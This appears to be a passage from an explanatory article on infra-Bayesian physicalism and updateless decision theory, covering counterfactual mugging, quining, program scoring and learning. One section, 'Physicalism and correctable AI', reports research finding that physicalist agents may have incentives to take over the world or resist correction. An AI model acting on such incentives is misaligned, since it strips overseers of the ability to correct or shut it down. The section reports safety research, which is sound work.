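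The bargain makes sense only if the agents care about fruit they will never see. An agent that maximizes observed rewards gets no reward for apples in another universe. A loss on (y, α) can count those apples because it depends on which computations run, not on who observes them. Dai's utility function can also count them because it covers every program in the world, including those that send no input to the AI.

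Stating goals in this way limits what an agent can value. Dai has pointed out that UDT's utility function cannot express indexical values, meaning values that refer to "me" or "here". A physicalist agent can be selfish, but every copy of it then has the same loss, so if one copy sees red and another sees green, neither can prefer that things go well for itself in particular.

### Evidence without updating

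An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence because, as in the red room example, each part of its policy matters only under some hypotheses.

Suppose the agent's program never runs under one hypothesis (prior weight 0.9) but does run under another (prior weight 0.1). Under the first hypothesis, the loss is 10. Under the second, the loss is 0 if the agent follows policy A and 10 if it follows policy B.

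| Policy | Loss without the agent (0.9) | Loss with the agent (0.1) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first hypothesis adds 9 to both totals, so the second one decides. An ordinary Bayesian would reason that it exists, drop the first hypothesis and raise the weight of the second to 1. The losses would then be 0 and 10, and it would also choose A. (This assumes that the loss doesn't depend on outputs the world leaves open. If it did, the policy could matter even in a world without the agent.)

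The same thing happens with observations. Take two hypotheses with a weight of 0.5 each. Under the first, the light is red with probability 0.9, and the right response to red is action 1. Under the second, the light is red with probability 0.1, and the right response to red is action 0. A wrong response to red gives a loss of 10, and there are no other losses.

If the policy gives action 1 after red, the agent loses only under the second hypothesis, and its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. If the policy gives action 0, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5. A Bayesian agent that saw red would update its probabilities for the two hypotheses to 0.9 and 0.1, and calculate expected losses of 1 for action 1 and 9 for action 0. These are twice as large because updating divides by the overall probability of red, 0.5. Both losses are divided by the same number, so the ranking of the actions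 doesn't change.

Kosoy told Filan that the formalism "is actually updateless", but that in practice the agent acts on the hypotheses that seem more likely given what it has seen. An updateless agent can choose differently from one that updates when its response to an observation also has effects where the observation never occurs. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's response to tails determines what it receives on heads, so an updateless agent still gives heads its full weight of 0.5 when choosing that response.

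### Which predictions the fair counterfactual covers

McAllister's formula, like the naive counterfactual, assumes that the program implements f on every input. Under the fair counterfactual, a predictor may run the agent's program on a history where π doesn't apply.

This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent walks into a room, sees the boxes and chooses. The predictor may have run the program only on the final history, which includes a record of the agent walking in. But the agent later does walk in, so the world computes that action too, even if on another machine. The history therefore satisfies the memory condition, π governs both the prediction and the choice, and the agent takes only the opaque box.

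For counterfactual mugging, let the loss be 10,000 minus the agent's winnings in dollars. To keep this within the theory, suppose that the money pays for computations the agent values and that the agent isn't selfish, since simulated lives can distort a selfish loss. The small agent first takes action 0, which means listening to Omega. Red means tails, green means heads, and action 1 after red means paying.

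If the coin lands heads, the light is green and Omega works out what the program would return on 0r. The agent never sees red, but the policy still applies on 0r because the only action in 0r is the first one, which the agent took, and the memory condition doesn't depend on observations. The fair agent therefore pays, as a UDT agent would.

The result can change if the tails branch is longer. Suppose that on tails Omega first asks whether the agent is willing to hear a request, and asks for the $100 only if the agent agrees. On heads, Omega could simulate the whole conversation, or it could start the program at the second question with a forged record of having agreed to the first. In the second case, nothing in the heads world depends on the program's answer to the first question, so the record fails the memory condition. The answer to the second question remains subject to Knightian uncertainty,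 and in the worst case the simulated copy refuses.

With heads and tails as separate hypotheses of weight 0.5, the fair agent's losses are:

| What Omega does on heads | Policy | Loss on heads | Loss on tails | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates both questions | Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Simulates both questions | Refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Forges the first answer | Pay | 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,050 |
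| Forges the first answer | Refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The fair agent pays if Omega simulates both questions and refuses if Omega forges the first answer. A naive agent pays in both cases, with an expected loss of 5,050 in each. Someone who expected to meet an Omega that forges records would do better to build the naive agent.

In the forged case, the result also depends on how the coin is described. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, the program's answers can't vary with the coin. A program that refuses in Omega's simulation would also refuse on tails, where the request is real and the agent is supposing that it pays. The calculation removes that half of the probability mass, which then counts as zero loss, leaving only the 5,000 from heads. The worst case for the paying policy is then a program that pays on both sides, with a loss of 5,050. Refusing still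 has a loss of 10,000, so the fair agent pays after all. Kosoy and Appel's definitions allow either description, so they don't settle what the agent should do here.

### Supposing that a program does otherwise

All these theories need an account of what would happen if a program returned something other than what it actually returns. McAllister's formula takes M as given, without a method for calculating it. Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that nobody had fully formalized UDT.

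In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds the same gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent supposes something impossible, that a function whose output on X is A had output B instead. They don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under this supposition, which they acknowledge is the main open question for their theory.

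Kosoy and Appel settle how to make the supposition by defining both of their counterfactuals exactly, but the results are only as good as the agent's hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box because its hypothesis links the contents of the opaque box to the output of G. If every hypothesis in its prior treated the contents as independent of G, the agent would take both boxes under the same formula. The agent therefore still has to learn what depends on its program.

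Schwarz also doubts that the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The researcher Jessica Taylor has described an alternative called policy-dependent source code, in which the agent's expectations about its own source code depend on the policy it chooses. An agent that takes one box concludes that it has a one-boxer's code, and that the predictor examined this code and filled the opaque box. The agent doesn't have to imagine that any program returns the wrong output. Taylor's proposal lets the program vary while mathematics stays fixed, which is the reverse of Kosoy and Appel's approach.

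Taylor's approach suits agents that don't know their own code. It would be hard to combine with the physicalist theory, in which the agent finds itself in a hypothetical world by looking for G. Many different programs implement any given policy, so the agent would need a rule for which of them to look for. A predictor might also treat two of these programs differently even though both take one box. Supposing that the agent has different code also means supposing a different past, such as one in which the engineer who wrote the code years ago typed something else. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the engineer typed the same text, and only what the text computes is different.

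Taylor has also raised a problem for causal decision theory involving a demon that searches for violations of the laws of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. The demon should make no difference, since there are no violations to find. But a causal agent imagines its action changing while everything that led to the action stays the same. This is physically impossible, so in the case it imagines, the demon destroys the universe. The physicalist agent can avoid this problem because its hypothesis pairs each computational universe with physical states that fit it. If G returned 1, the agent's chip would also have arrived at 1 by lawful steps, and a demon that ran G again to check would get 1 too.

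### How updateless the agents are

Ogren's 2025 revision of the theory describes physicalist agents as using functional decision theory, and adds that a version based on causal decision theory would be considerably more complicated because it would have to define time or causation. The description fits the naive counterfactual well, and it also fits what the fair agent does in Newcomb's problem and in the usual form of counterfactual mugging. It fits less well when Omega forges part of the record, because Omega is still evaluating the agent's own function, and functional decision theory makes no exception for copies with false memories. Kosoy told Filan, more cautiously, that infra-Bayesian agents behave in a way that is "more or less equivalent" to functional decision theory in Newcomb-like situations.

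Kosoy has since proposed a standard for learning that ignores the side effects of the agent's own computations and makes allowances for choices the agent makes at random. Kosoy acknowledges that critics could call both of these further departures from updatelessness, and defends them with a principle from Yudkowsky's earlier work on timeless decision theory: a fair problem depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it reaches the decision.

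Dai has become unsure whether UDT is on the right track. Kosoy replied that no old formalization of UDT was correct, but that the intuition behind it and many of its recommendations are largely justified. Dai remained sceptical, partly because promising approaches to philosophical problems often run into new problems.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Abram Demski, 2024) discusses the conflict between updatelessness and learning. In its version of counterfactual mugging, Omega returns every week and uses the same coin toss each time. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for another $100 each week, forever. If it had landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid after tails. Judged from the prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so a UDT agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people would eventually feel foolish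 for giving up so much for a world that never existed.

Demski's deeper worry is that a UDT agent might never learn which problem it faces. Suppose its prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for having policies that update on evidence. The agent lives on Earth and will never meet these lizards, but it still refuses Omega's request if their reward is large enough. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains many such worlds.

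Demski therefore considers a requirement called Eventual Learning. The agent always acts on a prior that it has updated on its observations up to some earlier point, and that point keeps moving forward. Such an agent can pay Omega at first, but it eventually accepts that the coin landed tails. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general idea as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

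Demski also suggests having the heads and tails branches bargain with each other. Suppose Omega will come five times, the agent has $500, and the bargain maximizes the product of the agent's final wealth in the two branches. If the agent never pays, the product is 500 × 500 = 250,000. Paying twice gives 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, and paying three times gives 30,500 × 200 = 6,100,000. Paying twice is best, so the agent helps the other branch but stops after two payments.

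Demski considers the objection that any agent that updates has an incentive to make itself updateless. Demski replies that this assumes a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged, which nobody had proved as far as Demski knew. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results in *Understanding Trust* (2025) on when agents keep their properties over time, including agents that use several versions of UDT.

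In a December 2025 comment on Demski's essay, Kosoy agreed that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn. To learn, it must eventually act on something like updated beliefs, and then it can't stay entangled forever with a world that didn't happen. Kosoy thinks an agent should act from its prior about physics but learn about logic. Kosoy also believes the proposed standard for learning implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved this.

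The fair counterfactual already treats physics and logic differently in this way. Demski also considers a mugging in which Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose the agent gives each value of the digit a weight of 0.5. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for $100. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid had the digit been 0.

If the agent learns the digit only from Omega, the calculation is the same as for the coin. The losses are 5,050 for paying and 10,000 for refusing, so the agent pays. But suppose the agent first calculates the digit on its own computer, and Omega includes the computer's report in its simulation. If the digit is 1, Omega must simulate the agent reading a report that the digit is 0. This report is false, so the history fails the computer condition and the policy doesn't apply to the simulated copy. In the worst case,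 the copy refuses and the agent gets nothing. The losses are now 10,050 for paying and 10,000 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

A UDT agent with the same prior would pay in both cases. The fair agent refuses as soon as it has checked the digit, even on Omega's first visit, whereas Eventual Learning would let it keep paying for a while. Kosoy's later, more lenient standard for learning allows the agent to keep paying if Omega uses a new digit each time.

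## How the agent knows its code, and how codes are scored

A physicalist agent looks for its own program in hypothetical worlds, so it needs the program's text. Its designers can't paste the finished text into the program, because that would make the program longer and the copy out of date. Quining avoids this problem.

### A program with access to its own text

The trick also works in English:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

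Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line again. The phrase appears once as an instruction and once as material to copy, so the line doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself.

The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, shows that a program can obtain its own text in this way and then use it in any calculation. Let f be a procedure that takes the text of a program and an input h. The theorem gives a program e whose output on every h is f(e, h). The proof builds e in three steps:

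1. For any program t with two inputs, let D(t) be the text of a program that takes one input, h, and runs t on the pair (t, h). Writing D(t) only requires copying t into a template twice, once as instructions and once as data.
2. Let b be the program that takes a pair (t, h) and computes f(D(t), h).
3. Let e be D(b).

Then e(h) = b(b, h) = f(D(b), h) = f(e, h).

For a physicalist agent, f is a decision procedure that takes a program's text and a history h. It calculates the loss L_pol of every policy the program might follow, picks the first policy whose loss is within a small margin ε of the lowest, and returns that policy's action on h. The agent G is the program that the recursion theorem gives for this f.

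The procedure doesn't use h until the last step, so G finds the same policy on every history and then carries out the part that applies to h. The search never runs G, so there is no infinite regress. It uses G's source code only to identify which programs in a computational universe belong to the agent. Even with its source code, G has to finish the search to learn what it will do.

This defines a good agent but isn't a practical way to build one. The small agent has 32 policies to check. With one extra round of observation and action, it would have 21 histories and about two million policies; with two extra rounds, 85 histories and about 4 × 10^25 policies.

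### Agents that don't know their code

People can't print out their own source code, which Dai lists among the open problems for UDT in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. This apparently keeps them from treating the link between their decision and a predictor's as a well-defined mathematical problem, which an agent with its own code can do.

Kosoy answers by distinguishing two uses of the theory. The prescriptive use is to give people a procedure for making decisions. The procedure can obtain its own code by quining, even if the person carrying it out can't obtain their own code. Kosoy compares this to running a physicalist agent inside yourself, with your own prior and utility function. The descriptive use is to measure how well an agent decides. Whoever does the measuring must know the agent's code, but the agent doesn't have to.

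The prescriptive answer works best for unselfish goals, because a selfish goal refers to the person's own program and quining supplies only the text of the procedure.

Kosoy has also suggested that people may have something like unconscious access to their code, in the form of an intuition about which minds would count as "you". Another option is to let the agent be uncertain about its code. Kosoy and Appel listed this as a research direction in 2021, and later added that quining might make it unnecessary. If humans are Cartesian agents, the problem doesn't arise, because a Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to know its code.

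### More than one quine

A decision procedure can be written as many different quines. Adding a comment, or reordering the code without changing what it does, produces a different text that also refers to itself. Suppose A and B are two such programs with the same prior and loss function. A evaluates a policy on the assumption that A follows it, while B evaluates it on the assumption that B does.

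A and B can therefore make different decisions in the same situation, and both decisions are correct by the theory's standards. Kosoy concludes that the theory can give several answers when taken as advice, and suggests that this might help with two problems in which an updateless agent earns less than a causal one.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

Kosoy discussed one of these problems in *Identity and quining in UDT*, an early post under the name Squark. Omega fills the boxes as in Newcomb's problem, but it simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place instead of simulating the player. A UDT agent sees no difference from the usual problem, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because Omega filled the opaque box based on the simulated UDT agent's choice to take only that box. A UDT agent that knew it was about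 to face this problem would want to change its own decision theory.

In that post, Kosoy blamed the fact that a UDT agent identifies itself by its source code and ignores where the code came from. If a designer knows that Omega will simulate a UDT agent no matter what the designer builds, the designer should build an agent that takes both boxes. Kosoy therefore proposed agents that work out which program their designer should have written.

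Omega could instead simulate one of these new agents. Kosoy expected that the new agent would then take both boxes, find the opaque one empty and leave with $1,000. This isn't a failure from the designer's point of view, because the opaque box is empty whatever the designer builds. A commenter, Manfred, objected that the agent's decision controls what is in the box, so it should take the $1,000,000.

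Another commenter objected that the anti-Newcomb problem shows little, because anyone can invent a world that punishes one particular algorithm, for example by destroying any machine that runs it. Kosoy replied that such a world punishes the algorithm whatever it decides. In the anti-Newcomb problem, any two players who make the same choice receive the same amount of money, so it is reasonable to expect a good decision theory to handle it.

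The later suggestion about quines keeps the agent's code as its identity. Suppose Omega simulates A:

| Player | Boxes taken | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | Opaque only | $1,000,000 |
| B | Both | $1,001,000 |
| Causal agent | Both | $1,001,000 |

B does as well as the causal agent here, and it can still take one box in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, where Omega simulates B itself.

The table assumes that B's hypotheses treat A's output as independent of B's. A then takes one box and B takes two, which is consistent with B's belief. If B instead believes that the two programs always act alike, it takes only the opaque box, as A does, so that belief also turns out to be true. Choosing a different quine therefore leads to a different decision only if the prior also treats the two quines as separate programs, even though they apply the same theory.

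An Omega that simulates B would reverse the results for A and B. No quine does best against every Omega, and Kosoy has not proposed a rule for choosing a quine.

### Three players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Dai's version, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0.

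Dai imagines that Omega has built two AIs that use timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. You submit a third AI, and Omega's AIs can read its code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play once, and neither knows which opponent it has.

Suppose you submit a causal agent, which always defects. Each of Omega's two AIs is equally likely to face the other, which will make the same choice it does, or yours. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 on average, and defecting is worth 1. Omega's AIs therefore cooperate, and your AI gets 6 whenever it plays. If you submit a timeless agent, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. So you do better by submitting the causal agent, even if you use timeless decision theory yourself.

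Dai saw a connection with the anti-Newcomb problem. In both, the causal agent profits because the other agents' choices depend on one another and not on the causal agent's choice. Dai described the three-player game as a model of a human-built AI meeting an alien AI in space, where each side must decide whether to build up arms.

*99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a larger version, with 99 agents that use logical decision theory (a family that includes UDT) and one causal agent. Yudkowsky imagines replacing the causal agent with "LDT-Prime", a slight variant of the logical agents that doesn't see its choice as correlated with theirs. LDT-Prime would do as well as the causal agent in the tournament and better in other Newcomb-like problems. The causal agent's advantage therefore comes from being different from the other players and doesn't require causal reasoning.

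Yudkowsky also argues that the tournament is unfair, because the logical agents face opponents who mirror them while the causal agent doesn't. But the essay concedes that the situation seems natural, and that a causal agent could earn more in it.

A different quine could serve as LDT-Prime. If Omega's two AIs run A and you submit B, B can defect while the others cooperate. But every designer has the same reason to submit a different quine. If three designers submit three different quines, and each program treats the others as independent of it, all three defect and get 1 each, whereas three copies of A would have got 5 each.

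Kosoy has worked on the three-player game in more detail, with different priors instead of different quines. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy described "infra-Bayesian haggling", which was then unpublished. Each agent starts by trying for its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands. When a group of agents can guarantee what its members demand, it fixes its strategy, and the other agents continue.

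According to Kosoy, three identical haggling agents always end up cooperating. If two lower their demands at the same pace and the third is much slower, the third may defect while the others cooperate. If all three have very different paces, they may all defect. Kosoy had first claimed that haggling always leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome is better for everybody, but later in the discussion withdrew the claim and called it half-baked.

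Kosoy also argued that a good decision theory can't give a unique answer in every game. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. Any sensible agent swerves if its opponent is a rock, because a rock never will. Two agents that follow the same ideal theory must share the risk or take turns, so each does worse against the other than a rock would.

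Dai found the account of the three-player game plausible but wasn't persuaded that it solves the problem. Whether it does depends on whether the mathematics works out, what happens to the monotonicity principle and how an agent should choose its prior. Dai said it would be unsatisfying if that choice were arbitrary. Kosoy thinks the prior is subjective, and that different priors suit different universes. The suggestion that quines might resolve the two problems is less developed than haggling, since it consists of a short note.

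### Scoring a program

When the agent calculates L_pol, it varies the policy π and keeps the source code G fixed. The small agent compares 32 policies this way, but G implements only one of them. The calculation shows which policy would be best for an agent with this code, but it doesn't measure how good the code is.

Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.6 gives each program a score, which they call its physicalist intelligence. Let G* be the policy that G actually implements, and let ξ be a probability distribution over policies that serves as a baseline. The score is

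g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ}[L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ)],

where ζ is the prior and L is the loss function. In words, it measures how unlikely a policy drawn at random from the baseline is to do at least as well as G. If one policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of policies that match the program.

For the small agent, take the earlier example in which the light after action 0 is red with probability 0.6, and suppose that starting with action 1 always gives a loss of 1. Let the baseline give all 32 policies the same probability. The scores are then:

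| First action, response to red, response to green | Expected loss | Policies at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.48 | 8 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.52 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 16 | 1 |
| 1, any, any | 1.00 | 32 | 0 |

The best score is 3 bits because four policies tie for best. They differ only in what they do on histories that begin with action 1. A different baseline would give different scores. If half of the baseline's probability were on those four policies, the best score would be 1 bit.

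In the definition, the fair counterfactual refers to the text of G, and so does a selfish loss function. The score therefore compares a program with other policies for an agent with the same text, not with other programs, so it can't help a designer choose between quines. In the anti-Newcomb problem, for example, A and B each make the best choice available to an agent with their own code, so both get the highest possible score, although B wins $1,000 more.

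Kosoy and Appel suggest using a simplicity prior for the baseline, so that policies with shorter descriptions are more likely. A random policy then has some chance of being G* itself, which limits the score. A program 10,000 bits long can't score much more than 10,000 bits, because its own text describes its policy.

The limit may penalize the wrong programs. Kosoy has proposed a related measure of agency, ADAM, which doesn't require an agent's goals or prior as inputs. A commenter on *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* worries that some very agentic programs would get low ADAM scores, because explicit optimization algorithms are simple. The same concern applies to physicalist intelligence with a simplicity baseline, since brute-force search is explicit optimization and takes few lines of code.

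### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

An uncomputable agent like AIXI has no source code, so it has nothing to look for in a hypothetical world, and Definition 1.6 doesn't give it a score. A physicalist counterpart to AIXI would have to be a program with an infinite score, and Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define one.

They considered relaxing the definition to allow an agent whose responses to different histories come from separate programs, with no single program that generates them all. Such an agent would be ideal if its policy were exactly the best one for an agent with its code:

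L_pol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ) = min over π of L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ).

This is difficult because G appears on both sides. Changing the code to implement a better policy also changes which code the agent looks for, and a different policy might then be best. For example, if the only possible codes were one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1, the best policy for each might be the one the other implements. Kosoy and Appel know of no obvious solution to the general problem.

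An agent that settles for almost the lowest loss avoids this difficulty, because quining gives it a fixed text before the search begins. Kosoy and Appel therefore expect, but haven't proved, that programs can have arbitrarily high finite scores. With a finite time horizon there are finitely many policies, so the scores have an upper limit if the baseline gives each policy a nonzero probability. A proof would need an infinite-horizon version of the theory, which the 2021 article doesn't contain. The article lists the question as open.

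### Whether AIXI's prior already covers physicalism

AIXI uses Ray Solomonoff's prior, which is universal. This means that, for any computable prior, Solomonoff's prior gives every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the computable prior gives it. A selfish physicalist agent behaves like a Cartesian agent whose prior favours observations that the agent's code is likely to receive in some simple physical world. It might seem that AIXI's prior already includes this one, and that AIXI would therefore learn to reason like a physicalist after a limited number of mistakes.

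Kosoy and Appel reply that the constant can be extremely small. Describing the physicalist prior in Cartesian terms requires the agent's source code, because the prior depends on where that code runs. AIXI has no source code to include. If hypotheses can contain several copies of the agent, the description also needs the loss function, which determines how the copies count.

A computable agent has code, but Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent's intelligence relative to Solomonoff's prior can't exceed the length of its shortest description, so a highly intelligent agent must have a long description. If the shortest description of an agent's code is a million bits long, physicalism starts with a weight of about 2^−1,000,000, and the agent would need a lot of data to overcome that low weight.

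Translating a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one also requires the agent's code, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives little weight to the idea that it is separate from the world. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of a hypothesis relative to the agent's own code, which the agent could get by quining. The code would then add nothing to the length, and for selfish agents the Cartesian and physicalist views would start with roughly equal weight. This might let Cartesian algorithms reason like physicalists.

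The reply is less certain for agents with limited computing time. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that such agents can be intelligent without long descriptions. They think a similar penalty might come from the number of environment states needed for the translation, but they haven't worked this out.

### Physicalism and correctable AI

If AI systems won't readily learn physicalism, designers could build it in, for example to protect against acausal attacks. Kosoy has warned that this could backfire. Some researchers hold that AI systems become less willing to let people correct them or shut them down (less corrigible) as they become more capable, and Kosoy considers infra-Bayesian physicalism an interesting example in favour of this view.

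The short-sighted agent, the forecaster and the debaters all had an incentive to take over the world. These methods are meant to keep an AI safe without teaching it what people value. From these cases, Kosoy concludes that adding physicalism to most methods of this kind would be counterproductive. Physicalism would suit PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that learns its user's values, or something similar. If acausal attacks are a serious threat, methods that don't involve learning values might be doomed, because they would be unsafe with physicalism and open to attack without it.

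The debate example depends on the monotonicity principle, so the 2025 revision weakens that example. The other two examples require only that the agent care about which inputs its code receives and not about where or when the code runs.

### Predicting yourself without your code

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Hutter, who devised AIXI, puts the agent inside its own model of the world in a different way. Each of the Bayesian agent's hypotheses describes a "universe" that includes both the environment and the agent's own policy. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and learns about itself in the same way it learns about everything else.

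The agent's actions are then evidence about other agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice it does. With Dai's payoffs, it expects 5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, and neither player needs to read the other's code. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a simplicity prior makes agents expect some similarity between themselves and others, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. This matters for the choice between quines, because B would need a reason to think that A, which applies the same theory, will act differently.

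Kosoy and Appel's agent must not predict itself in this way, because it doesn't rescale the remaining probability when it supposes an action. An evidential agent does rescale, so in the earlier example, where lifting the right hand has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 5, it divides 0.5 (0.1 × 5) by 0.1 and gets the correct loss of 5. This fails for an action with probability zero, because the agent would have to divide by zero.

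Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent can't have the true hypothesis, whereas the convergence results of Meulemans and colleagues require the agent's hypotheses to include the true universe. To meet this requirement while still covering every computable universe, Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. They prove that their agents come to play strategies that are nearly the best responses given the agents' beliefs, including beliefs about how similar they are to the other players.

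An agent of this kind can be ignorant of its own code, as people are. The drawback is that its hypotheses are still about its own actions and observations. It doesn't search a physical world for places where its program runs, so Kosoy and Appel's objections to bridge rules still apply to it.

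## What the agent must be able to trust in order to learn

An agent that picks its policy from a bad prior can keep making the same mistakes for as long as it exists. Learning theorists guard against this with regret bounds. An agent's regret is how much more it loses than it would have if it had known the truth from the start, and a regret bound is a proven limit on that difference. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) introduces the fair counterfactual to make such bounds possible but does not prove any.

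### A free experiment

In 2022 Kosoy described to Filan the simplest bound on the agent's loss that these ideas should allow. Under this bound, if the agent can learn from an experiment which universe it is in, and committing to the experiment doesn't increase its loss, then its loss is the same as if it had known from the start. If the experiment reveals only which class of universes it is in, the agent does as well as if it had known the class.

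For example, give the small agent two hypotheses with a weight of 0.5 each. After action 0, the light is red under one hypothesis and green under the other. The right second action is 1 in the red universe and 0 in the green one, and a wrong second action adds 10 to the loss. An agent that ignores the light loses 5 on average. An agent that takes action 0 and responds correctly to the light loses nothing, or 1 if action 0 itself adds 1 to the loss. In general, if the experiment adds at most c to the loss, the regret is at most c, because the agent can run the experiment and then do whatever is best in the universe it finds.

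The agent has to trust its memory of the experiment, which is why the bound needs the fair counterfactual. A similar bound applies to calculations. If the agent loses nothing by running a program on its computer, it does as well as if it had known the output beforehand. This requires the agent to trust the computer.

Few real experiments give a conclusive result without any loss to the agent. In April 2025, after removing the monotonicity principle, Ogren said the biggest gap left in the framework was its missing link to learning theory. Filling it would require defining regret in a way that lets physicalist agents learn, and then proving regret bounds. Ogren considers such bounds essential for proving that an agent is safe, and also a possible way to define what makes an algorithm an agent.

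Kosoy has since proposed a definition, probably between April 2025, when Ogren still listed the problem as future work, and December 2025, when Kosoy referred to a "no-regret criterion" in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

### Why the agent studies mathematics

Trial and error is a poor way to learn about the physical world if some errors are permanent. Learning theorists call these errors traps. Suppose a machine has two buttons. One gives a prize, for a loss of 0, and the other destroys the agent, for a loss of 1. Pressing neither gives a loss of 0.3. An agent that thinks either button is equally likely to be fatal expects to lose 0.5 by pressing one, so it presses neither and loses 0.3. An agent that knew which button was safe would lose 0, so the first agent's regret is 0.3. It can't reduce this regret by experimenting, however long it has.

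Learning about the world is much easier without traps. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that has finitely many hypotheses and acts in episodes, with nothing carried over from one to the next. A standard algorithm can then try the policies that would be best under each hypothesis and gradually favour those that do well.

Computations have no traps if the agent can ignore the side effects of running them. A program gives the same output every time it runs, so an unhelpful experiment wastes only time. Kosoy therefore asks the agent to learn about computable mathematics and to keep its prior about physics.

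This is useful because planning is itself a mathematical problem. Once the prior about physics is fixed, finding the policy with the lowest expected loss is a calculation. The agent with the two buttons never finds out which one is fatal, but it can work out that leaving both alone has the lowest expected loss under its prior.

The proposal therefore splits a physicalist hypothesis into two parts. The first, M, is a belief about the computational universe y, and it comes from a class of such beliefs that the agent has to learn about. The second is the prior about physics, which specifies what the manifest facts α might be for each y. Together they give a joint belief Ξ about y and α.

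The two parts must be compatible. As before, the true universe y must be in α. If α also contains another universe, y′, the prior must allow the same α when y′ is the true one. As in the 2025 revision, M also can't specify an output that physics doesn't determine.

Kosoy sketches how a prior favouring simple physics could meet the first two requirements. Each physical hypothesis is a program that decides which universes belong to α. To decide about y′, the program can look up what other programs output in y and in y′, and it may exclude y′ only if at least one of those outputs differs between the two. Kosoy leaves open whether the theory should also allow hypotheses that don't divide into a mathematical part and a physical part.

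### Simulator, Learner and Controller

The agent in the proposal consists of three modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Runs the programs that the Learner asks for and reports the results |
| Learner | Chooses the experiments and writes a program for the Controller |
| Controller | Runs that program to choose actions in the outside world |

In the training phase, the Learner and the Simulator exchange commands and reports. Their experiments are like thought experiments, such as a rough simulation of a plan. In the deployment phase, the Controller runs the finished program, receives observations and acts on them, but the Learner never sees an outside observation.

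The length of the training phase is τ, which Kosoy calls computational time. Kosoy assumes that the Simulator can run any computation, and that any program that halts will run fast if τ is large enough.

A policy is now a rule that takes the record of the Learner's exchange with the Simulator so far and assigns probabilities to the Learner's next command for the Simulator and the next symbol of the Controller's program. A metapolicy μ assigns a policy μ(τ) to every training length τ. An agent with ten steps of training needs a different policy from one with a million, and Kosoy's standard applies to the whole series of policies.

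### Following a metapolicy

To compare metapolicies, the agent has to suppose that its code follows one of them. Let D_S, D_L and D_C be the source codes of the Simulator, the Learner and the Controller. The agent gets the Learner's code by quining. The combination D_S ⊗ D_L ⊗ D_C stands for the complete process, in which the Learner trains with the Simulator, the Controller loads the resulting program, and that program gives probabilities for the next outside action.

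A computational universe y is consistent with metapolicy ν at training length τ if it meets two conditions:

- For every shorter length k < τ and every training record h of fewer than k steps, D_L(y, k, h) = ν(k, h).
- For every length k ≤ τ and every history h of outside actions and observations, (D_S ⊗ D_L ⊗ D_C)(y, k, h) = (D_S ⊗ ν ⊗ D_C)(y, k, h).

The set of these universes is C^τ_ν. At the current length τ, only the second condition applies, so the definition fixes what the modules do together but not what the Learner does on its own.

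One purpose is to make the agent ignore side effects. Suppose one policy tests a plan by simulating a suffering person in full detail, while another reaches the same plan with a cruder estimate. If the Controller would behave identically in every computational universe, the two policies have the same consistent universes, so the agent can't count the simulated suffering or the extra electricity against the first policy. Kosoy wants this because an agent that worried about the effects of each experiment couldn't experiment freely enough to learn.

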